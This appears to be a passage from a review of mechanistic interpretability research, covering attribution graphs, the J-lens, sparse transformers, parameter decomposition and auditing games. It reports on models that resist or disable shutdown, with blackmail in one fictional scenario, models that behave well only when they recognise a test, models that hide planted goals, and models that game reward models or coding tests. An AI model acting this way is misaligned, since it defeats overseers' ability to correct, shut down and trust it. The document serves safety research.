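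The researchers also studied a model that others had trained to exploit supposed biases in the programs that score its answers. One supposed bias was that the programs gave higher scores to poems that ended with an extra verse about the poem itself. Features for these biases were active in every conversation the researchers tested, whatever the subject. Inhibiting these features cut the probability that the model would start such a verse from about 48% to 12%. However, the researchers knew the model's hidden aim in advance, and they warned that the method would quite likely miss a dangerous computation in another model.

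### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph covers a narrower range of inputs than the name circuit, even though its features come from a dictionary for the whole model. A feature can respond to any text, but the error terms and attention weights are specific to one prompt, and pruning keeps only what mattered for that prompt. Wang and colleagues could test one set of heads on thousands of sentences, while Lindsey and colleagues had to make another graph to explain the Oakland prompt.

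Researchers can look for features and links that recur across graphs, but recurrence is hard to detect because features are often more specific than the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Two graphs may therefore contain different features that do the same job, and Lindsey and colleagues treat the overlap they find as a lower bound on how far a mechanism generalises.

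Another approach is to study connections that do not depend on the prompt. Part of the link between two features is fixed by how closely the direction that one writes matches the direction that the other reads. Ameisen and colleagues call this a virtual weight. Many large virtual weights are meaningless, because with millions of features sharing the residual stream, two features can match closely by accident and never be active together. The researchers reduced this interference by multiplying the virtual weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by a measure of how strongly the two are active together:

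$$V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}$$

The formula gives zero for features that are never active together, and many of the remaining connections made sense. But the zeros also hide cases where one feature consistently keeps another from activating, as when a familiar name suppresses the features for being unable to answer. The formula also leaves out connections that pass through attention.

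The approach worked best for addition. On the prompt "36+59=", some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku dealt with the last digits while others estimated the size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues then examined feature activity across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found a more general version of the same structure. For example, features for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 fed into features for sums ending in 5.

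The results of interventions largely matched the traced computation. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the "ends in 9" features should likewise have given 92, with the last digit coming from 6 and 6, but the model answered 91.

Addition is unusually easy to study because researchers can check every feature on every sum. They still mislabelled some features when they relied only on examples from ordinary text. They thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. Outside a few areas such as addition, they found the connections between features across prompts mostly hard to understand.

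### The J-lens and the J-space

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for a general principle in how Claude organises information. They drew on global workspace theory from neuroscience, which holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel and that people become aware of something when it enters a shared workspace that all of these processes can access. The researchers asked whether some of Claude's representations serve as a similar workspace, and took no position on whether Claude has experiences.

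Their main tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, finds the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when someone slightly changes each input. Gurnee and colleagues calculated the effect of small changes to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ on the final layer at that position and all later ones, then averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts:

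$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

To read an activation, the method multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and converts the result into word scores in the usual way. The logit lens skips the multiplication and treats every layer as if it used the final layer's directions, which works poorly in early layers. Averaging over many prompts separates an activation's general tendency to make the model say "spider" from its effect in one sentence.

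The J-lens gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The J-space is the set of activations that researchers can build by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in Claude's activations. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it carries abstract content between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers.

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" needs an unspoken intermediate step, like the Dallas prompt. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the right new answer on 70% of 50 two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5. These swaps worked at earlier layers than swaps of the answers themselves, which suggests that the "spider"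 direction was not just encoding the answer "8".

To find out whether the J-space was special, Gurnee and colleagues made representations of concepts without using the J-lens. They divided each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and swapped the parts separately:

| What the model had to do | Success when swapping the J-space part | Success when swapping the rest | J-space part's share of variance |
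|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item it had thought of | 59% | 5% | 6–7% |
| Answer a two-step question | 61% | 28% | 10–15% |

In the first test, success meant that the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers, while in the second it had to be the most likely. The researchers chose J-lens directions for their effect on what the model says, which partly guarantees the first result, so the second is more informative. When they also prevented the rest of the representation from changing the concept's J-space part in later layers, its success rate on two-step questions fell from 28% to 6%.

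Other information affects Claude's output without passing through the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the J-lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

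They also suppressed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. Even the strongest suppression hardly affected performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions or sentiment classification, but accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on translation and summarising fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says in its public summary that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which is too sweeping. The model did much better on maths problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly, presumably because it no longer needed to hold the intermediate results internally.

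In the middle layers, MLPs amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but did not amplify the output directions of individual neurons more than random ones. This evidence comes from the model's weights and fits the idea that many parts of the model can read what is in the J-space. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific theory, questioned the team before publication. In their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they note that the study changed partly in response.

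### A general finding without an inventory of parts

The J-space result leaves most of the model unexplained, so it is not model-level understanding. It does not explain how Claude produces grammatical Spanish or recalls a simple fact. Greenblatt's standard requires picking a part of the model at random, and this result would usually explain little about that part. Its scope is closest to that of the account of copy suppression on ordinary text.

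The J-space account covers a much wider range of inputs than a circuit or an attribution graph, and it makes predictions about prompts that nobody has tried. For example, if Claude has to reason with an unspoken concept, changing that concept in the J-space should change the answer. Knowing this could be useful long before anyone has catalogued every feature, and even a complete catalogue might not reveal it.

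The predictions often fail. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the same swap would work across different questions, so that replacing France with China would change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Only 76 of 192 swaps produced the right answer, rising to 101 when they doubled the strength. Swaps between countries worked best, and swaps between number words worked poorly. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the J-lens may have the wrong directions for them. The lens also has directions only for single tokens, so it can miss concepts that take several.

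Researchers also lack a clear way to tell in advance which tasks need the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish flexible reasoning from automatic processing, but they acknowledge that the difference is not always obvious and suggest that "automatic" could mean not needing the J-space. Under that definition, a task the model can still do after the ablation could never count against the theory. To test the theory, researchers would have to sort new tasks into the two groups before running the ablation.

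The J-lens has already helped change Claude's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write about relevant ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. In later tests without interruptions, its average dishonesty score on reports about invented software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating the J-lens directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but didn't change the original model's score.

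They also tested Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test. They caution that a model could carry out a well-practised harmful behaviour without using the J-space, and the J-lens might then show nothing unusual.

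## Language models trained to be simple enough to explain

Researchers can train a language model to be easier to explain, rather than tracing features in an already trained model such as Claude. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried training such a model by forcing most of its weights to be zero.

A weight sets how strongly one part of a network influences another, so a weight of zero means no connection. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every neuron connects to every number in the residual stream, which makes it easy to spread one concept over many neurons. In a weight-sparse transformer, each neuron has only a few connections, which pushes training toward keeping each concept in one place.

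The researchers began with a dense model. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Over the first half of training, they lowered the share of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point. They trained the models on Python code, and most had eight layers. They left one part dense, a table of which token tends to follow which, so that the sparse weights did not need to store common pairs.

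### Closing a quotation mark

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. They built the circuits from units much finer than whole attention heads, namely single neurons, single channels inside a head, and single numbers read from or written to the residual stream. A program learned which units to delete by minimising task errors and circuit size together, and it fixed each deleted unit at its average over the training text. The target was a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

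One task depends on the fact that a Python string can start with a single or a double quotation mark and has to end with the same kind. After `print("hello`, the next token should be `")`, and after `print('hello`, it should be `')`. The circuit has 12 units and nine connections, and it works in three steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
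2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key. The query at the end of the string is roughly constant, so the head attends to wherever this key is high, which is the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. A positive value raises the score of `")`, and a negative one raises the score of `')`.

Suppose multiplying the query by the key gives 5 at the opening mark and 0 at each of the 19 other tokens. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of these numbers, so the mark receives $e^5/(e^5+19)$, or 89%, of the attention. If the second neuron's signal is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs 0.89 for a double mark and −0.89 for a single one.

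Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A channel detects opening brackets, an attention head averages this signal over all the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If each opening bracket counts as 1, two brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.10 and one bracket gives 0.05. But two brackets in 50 tokens give 0.04, so the model should misclassify a long nested list as flat.

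Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the full model, and the model failed on long nested lists. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. These results are better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's score, because the researchers predicted errors on new inputs, and the errors occurred in both the whole model and dense models.

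### What sparsity costs

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits with the same performance in dense models that predicted text equally well. Making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gave both smaller circuits and better predictions.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. This is partly because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights waste most of that capacity. The researchers had also not managed to keep circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones, but they hope to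 reach the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. In a forum note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao writes that having to train new models is a downside, which the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

People want to understand dense models, so the team also tried to link sparse models to them. They trained a four-layer sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's before every attention and MLP layer. The training objective favored accurate text prediction even when the computation started in one model and finished in the other.

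The researchers took a prompt with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark to its single-mark value, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. This shows that the dense model has a direction with roughly the same function as the sparse model's signal, but not that it computes that signal in the same way. The evidence is also limited to two edits to one small model.

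### Necessary and sufficient

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, at a time when others in the field, including Google DeepMind's team, have turned to more immediately useful projects. He wants researchers to show that a circuit is both sufficient and necessary for a behaviour. If $L$ is the loss on the task, $M$ the model and $C$ the circuit, this means roughly

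$$\text{sufficient: } L(C) \approx L(M) \qquad\qquad \text{necessary: } L(M \setminus C) \gg L(M)$$

The circuit has to do the task when everything else is ablated, and the model has to fail when only the circuit is.

Each condition helps rule out a problem that the other allows. A sufficient circuit may leave out a second route to the same answer, which we can detect if the model still works with the circuit removed. A part can also be necessary without explaining much. GPT-2 Small cannot name anyone without the final step that turns the residual stream into word scores, but that step is the same for every task and does not explain how the model chooses a name. The necessity test is a special case of the completeness test that Wang and colleagues used for the name circuit, in which the entire circuit is removed.

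The sparse models' circuits passed both tests, because deleting a circuit's few units badly damaged performance on its task. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) studied another sparse model and reported more mixed results on 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. With 20 neurons per circuit, 14 of the circuits reproduced at least 95% of the model's probability for the right word. Only 11 were also necessary, meaning that removing them cut this probability to a fifth or less. For some prompts, the model evidently had another way to predict the same word.

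Gao says that his team's test of sufficiency is somewhat stricter than the one for the name circuit. His team takes averages over all the training text. Unlike the averages that Wang and colleagues used, these remove even the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to supply it. The sparse circuits are also far smaller. They handle what Gao considers roughly similar behaviours with about half a dozen channels and neurons, while the name circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each. He concedes that the comparison is awkward because only one of the models was trained to be simple.

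He wants this much understanding mainly because future AI systems will probably look very different from current ones. He compares a safety method that works for unknown reasons to fixing a program by switching settings until the fault goes away. Such a fix may stop working at any time, but someone who knows why a method works is more likely to notice when the reason no longer applies. He also expects models to share recurring patterns, so he thinks researchers would learn a lot from an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, about how to produce an interpretable GPT-2.

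The evidence is mixed on whether an explanation of one model applies to another. The failure on long lists found in sparse models also appeared in dense ones. But networks trained on the same sums have learned either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, depending on details of their design. An explanation of one model may therefore supply a good hypothesis about another, but the second model still has to be tested.

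Gao thinks the field can measure progress without a perfect definition of full understanding. One test he proposes is to replace a feature's activations with those that its description predicts and see whether the model still works. Another is to apply causal scrubbing, or something better, to circuits. The strictest versions he can think of give every existing method a score of zero, so researchers have to start with weaker versions and tighten them over time. Few people want to publish a circuit that looks no more impressive than earlier ones but has passed a harder test, and he thinks the field should give such work more credit.

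### Circuits that work but mislead

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the OpenAI experiments on a smaller scale, with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. But the pruning method could also find circuits for things the model does not do.

One test used a nonsense task in which the right answer was "when" after "when rita went to the woods," and "is" after "when leo went to the woods,". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 units that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10 units. A small circuit with a low loss is therefore not enough to show that the model performs the task.

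Another test used a simplified name task, with prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right answer is "him". The two people in the prompts used for pruning always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it must mostly have matched the first person. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and many of the 77 successful runs produced a circuit that got almost every same-gender prompt wrong.

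Some units also responded differently after pruning. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned one, so a label based on the pruned circuit would have misdescribed the full model.

These results may exaggerate the problem in OpenAI's circuits. Drori set deleted units to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that setting them to their average values might have been more faithful, although the circuit for choosing a pronoun would then have needed about 100 units. The experiments are also stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing. Drori's objection does not apply to their checks on the bracket circuit, because they ran those checks on the full model.

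### From tasks to the whole model

Gao aims to understand whole networks, but nearly all of this evidence comes from one task at a time. The tasks are also a favourable sample, because the researchers devised all 20 and analysed by hand only the three that looked simplest. Each of those three took a researcher about a day.

Even these three differ in how far the explanation of each circuit might extend beyond its task. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The researchers were optimistic that someone could have understood it without choosing a task first. Some of its units, but not all, also had a single clear meaning on all the training text. The corresponding parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and parts that the researchers left out for simplicity have another 1,217. The researchers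 thought this circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

Gao acknowledges in his essay that randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much less interpretable than those in the circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured something close to this by sampling nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models and testing whether a short description could capture when each weight matters on any text like the model's training data.

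For each weight, they found the places where setting it to zero changed the model's predictions most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs to pick out such places, and the researchers scored each program $f$ by

$$\text{score}(f) = \min\big(R(f),\; 1 - R(\text{not } f)\big)$$

Here $R(f)$ is the share of the damage removed by restoring the weight only where $f$ applies, and $R(\text{not } f)$ is the share removed by restoring it everywhere else. If the two shares are 80% and 10%, the score is 0.8. A weight passed if its score was at least 0.75 and the program applied to no more than half of the text.

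| Model | Same text used to write the program | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Matching dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, and the advantage grows as the test becomes stricter. But Greenblatt's standard requires researchers to understand a randomly chosen part almost every time, and in the best of these models they reliably succeeded with only about one weight in seven, or about one in four among the weights with the largest effects. A weight that failed may just need a longer description, and many weights have almost no effect. However, passing requires only a description of when a weight matters, not of what it contributes.

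Success on tasks is therefore good evidence that some behaviours have simple mechanisms in sparse models, but fairly weak evidence that most of the model is that simple. A commenter on Gao's essay asked whether researchers might explain every small region of the possible inputs and still have no explanation that holds for all of them, and the task results don't rule this out. Another commenter argued that full understanding is unattainable, because even one confident answer about a model requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it that could make the answer wrong. This commenter had also become less hopeful about settling for good but unproven arguments, because of self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer.

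Scale is another problem. Replying to Gao's forum announcement of the work (2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues accept that circuits for complex behaviours would be enormous at this level of detail, and that people might need automated tools to understand them. They also accept that some behaviours may have no simple description.

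### Splitting weights into mechanisms

Parameter decomposition describes a trained model's weights in different units without changing the model. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the first version in early 2025, and the interpretability company Goodfire published a more practical one that June. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training stores a model's mechanisms in its weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them.

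The method described in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* is the latest version. It writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents, and a small remainder $\Delta$:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent reads how far the incoming activations extend along one direction, $v_c$, and writes a corresponding amount of another direction, $u_c$. A second network estimates how much the model needs each subcomponent at each token, as a number $g_c$ from 0 to 1. Training favours decompositions that need few subcomponents at a time. It also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when each subcomponent runs at any strength between $g_c$ and 1.

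The last requirement distinguishes the method from ordinary pruning. Suppose one mechanism adds 3 to a word's score and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a pruning program could discard them as irrelevant. Parameter decomposition counts both as important because removing only one changes the score by 3. During training, the researchers test random combinations of strengths and use an "adversary", an optimisation program that searches for the most damaging combination.

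They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the table that turns tokens into vectors. The decomposition produced 9,972 active subcomponents, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. When the researchers gave the method up to eight times as much capacity, the number of active subcomponents barely changed. With sparse autoencoders, by contrast, a larger dictionary can split one feature into several, as when the San Francisco feature became eleven.

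To judge how much of the model the subcomponents capture, the researchers found the point in the original model's training when it had the same loss:

| What runs | Loss | Share of training compute matched |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed subcomponents, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with some estimated importance | 2.94 | 11.8% |

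With OpenAI's largest autoencoder replacing its activations at a single point, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute. Matching 11.8% across all the layers is better in that respect, though the model was vastly smaller. The guarantee that unneeded parts can be removed in any combination is also only partly met. The model's predictions stayed fairly close to normal when an adversary had 20 steps to find a damaging combination, but 160 steps were enough to wreck them. The researchers argue that complete resistance to such an adversary would not necessarily be desirable.

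This stricter test can change an explanation greatly, as in the case of the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. Ordinary pruning found six subcomponents that raise this to 90% through two easily understood routes. One carries the information that the princess is female to the next word, and the other detects the verb "lost" and favours a pronoun. The same six also worked when "lady" replaced "princess". But when the adversary could switch other subcomponents back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.05%. A circuit that withstood the adversary needed 150 subcomponents, and the researchers did not try to understand all of them.

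The six are sufficient in the usual sense, but they leave out whatever stops the model from predicting other words. The circuit for closing an angle bracket had a similar gap. Removing one group of attention subcomponents from the full model cut the probability of the right answer from 55% to 1.5%. Removing the same group from the isolated circuit made no difference, so a researcher who studied only the circuit would conclude that these subcomponents did not matter.

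This four-layer model appears to be the largest that anyone has decomposed in full. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), which appeared a few months later, describes this decomposition as the method's recent step up from toy models. The paper proposes a version that needs less compute because it recovers only the mechanisms behind a chosen subset of the data. That may make it practical to apply the method to larger models, but the result would again explain the model only on inputs that researchers chose.

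## Google DeepMind's proposal to judge interpretability by its uses

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up its earlier aim of explaining whole models through something close to complete reverse engineering. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes that researchers instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and judge their work by whether it measurably helps. Nanda told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field he once hoped for is probably dead.

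### Why the team changed its aim

The team was disappointed with its own and others' progress in reverse engineering. Superposition remains a problem, self-repair makes the results of ablations harder to interpret, and feature dictionaries leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. The team also doubts that models trained to be interpretable, as in Leo Gao's programme, will become efficient enough to compete with the most capable systems. Those systems have become harder to explain, because they reason at length and use tools over many turns.

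The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and thinks it would have learned faster by testing them on practical tasks. It kept improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, but could not say what a smaller reconstruction error would allow anyone to do. It learned more from trying to use the features. For example, poor results on harmful prompts led it to cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

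An earlier online dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, raised a similar problem with measuring how much of a model's performance an explanation recovers. One participant worried that an explanation of GPT-4 that scored 90% might cover only abilities that raise no safety concern. Another replied that the important differences between GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5 probably lie in a few places. If so, an explanation could cover those places and still score low. In both cases, the score does not show whether researchers have explained the abilities they care about.

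There are also more useful things to study than a few years ago. Models now sometimes recognise that they are being tested, or exploit flaws in their training. Researchers can also plant a hidden goal in a model to check their methods against a known answer.

The Google DeepMind team calls reverse engineering one bet among several. The team does not say this work should stop, but wants people to judge it by what it achieves on tasks, as they would any other approach.

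### Larger goals and proxy tasks

Researchers following this approach first choose a larger goal, which the team calls a North Star, such as detecting deception in future AI systems. Nobody can experiment on those systems yet, so the researchers also need a proxy task that lets them measure progress on current models. A proxy task is only worth using if success on it would convince them that they had moved closer to the goal. For deception, the task could be catching a model that lies when asked whether it faked test results.

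One of the team's main examples comes from Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which helped audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well to pass them. The larger goal is to stop models acting differently when tested, and the proxy task is to suppress a current model's awareness that it is being tested.

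Lindsey's group used a steering vector, which is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. The version that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In general, the method is

$$v = h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{ordinary}}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha v$$

where $h_{\text{test}}$ and $h_{\text{ordinary}}$ are activations on a prompt that suggests a test and one that does not, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When the group subtracted the vector, Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite the years of work that researchers had put into them.

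The 8% figure calls for some caution because the vector might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour. If it does, the intervention could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts this happened but says researchers should check. It also asks whether the model was recognising tests or only fictional scenarios. Anthropic's later J-lens experiment on blackmail, which used the same model, does not settle either question.

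This result did not require an explanation of how Sonnet 4.5 recognises a test, so it is not even task-level understanding. The Google DeepMind team says that the work applied skills from mechanistic interpretability and that a very incomplete understanding was enough.

### When to explore, and which methods to try first

The team also allows research that starts from curiosity, within limits. Researchers should begin in a setting that is likely to matter for future systems, such as long reasoning or real cases of deception. They explore freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task to test what they think they have found. If they cannot find one, they may extend the period once before moving on.

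One project compared a model trained to reason at length with the base model it came from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to check its work. The base model could also do this fairly well when given the word "Wait". The researchers therefore suspected that it lacked a way to determine when to go back. To test this, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when to go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

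The team leaves toy models and very small language models, including GPT-2 Small, off its list of promising settings. It asks for a stronger justification for studying them because their quirks may not appear in more capable models. Most of the detailed explanations so far, including the name circuit and the account of modular addition, come from such models.

Lindsey is more relaxed about exploration. His group finds tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not very helpful during the research. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. That work is Google DeepMind's leading example of a proxy task, but it also supports open exploration. Google DeepMind replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, so its exploration is more likely to succeed.

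For any project, the team recommends trying the simplest methods first, including ones that do not look inside the model. It did this when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, even after being instructed to allow the shutdown. The model was solving a series of maths problems and had been told in a message that asking for the next one would trigger the shutdown.

The researchers did not need circuits or features to explain this behaviour. They read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, although the behaviour could easily look like a drive for self-preservation. When they added that the shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied. The explanation may not apply to other models, since the research organisation Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models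 occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal or habit, and people who do not know what it is try to find out. Google DeepMind recommends this as a proxy task that tests understanding. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. Their model pursued high scores in unintended ways, and they had trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

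This is weaker evidence for interpretability than it may seem, because the participants received a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents. Google DeepMind notes that some solutions amounted to a sophisticated search for these documents, and an auditor of a real model might have none to find. Each tool's contribution is also hard to measure with human teams, because they cannot play again once they know the answer.

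Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. Each version learned its behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, and was trained not to confess by one of two methods. The agent could always chat with the model, and the researchers added one kind of tool at a time. With each tool, the agent made 16 attempts on every model, for a total of 896. An attempt succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

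| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a second AI writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having it write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of its answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

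The best tools were all black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box methods, which inspect or change a model's internals, raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models with the stronger training. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

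The agent caused some of these failures. One model cheats on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder surfaced features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. For a model biased against AI regulation, features about regulation helped the agent find the bias in 8 of 16 attempts, up from 1, compared with 15 for two of the black-box tools.

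The comparison also gave the black-box tools an advantage. The second AI could write prompts to follow up the agent's suspicions, while the sparse autoencoder and the logit lens used activations from 50 general prompts. A behaviour that appears only in special circumstances may not show up in those activations.

### What asking the model would have revealed

A white-box tool can appear useful when questioning the model would have worked just as well. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test of whether such tools add anything beyond questioning. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of them. A third of the models learned to explain their rule correctly, a third learned to explain it falsely, and the rest learned no explanation.

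An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict 90 others. Its accuracy was as follows:

| What the agent saw besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
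| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the models' explanations of themselves were truthful, asking for those explanations worked best. Otherwise the best method was relevance patching, which improved accuracy by about four or five points. Relevance patching traces the answer back through the network to estimate how much each piece of information affected it. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens gave no reliable improvement.

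Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any tool can add. Let $D$ be the decisions the agent has seen, $V$ the model's stated reasons, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it. For the best possible predictor,

$$\text{accuracy with } W - \text{accuracy without } W \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

The term $I$ is the amount of information that the tool gives about the decision beyond what the agent already has. If $I$ is 0.02 nats, the tool can add at most 10 percentage points. For comparison, learning the result of a fair coin toss gives 0.69 nats. If the agent has already learned from the model everything the tool could show, the tool adds nothing.

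The researchers then examined what the tools were measuring. Whether the rule used a piece of information accounted for 55.5% of the variation in scores with relevance patching, but only 2.3% with the logit lens. With the logit lens, 46.8% of the variation depended only on which piece of information it was. The logit lens could show that the model had represented a car's colour, for example, without showing whether colour affected the decision. This criticism is more specific than a low score in a game because it identifies what a better tool would have to measure.

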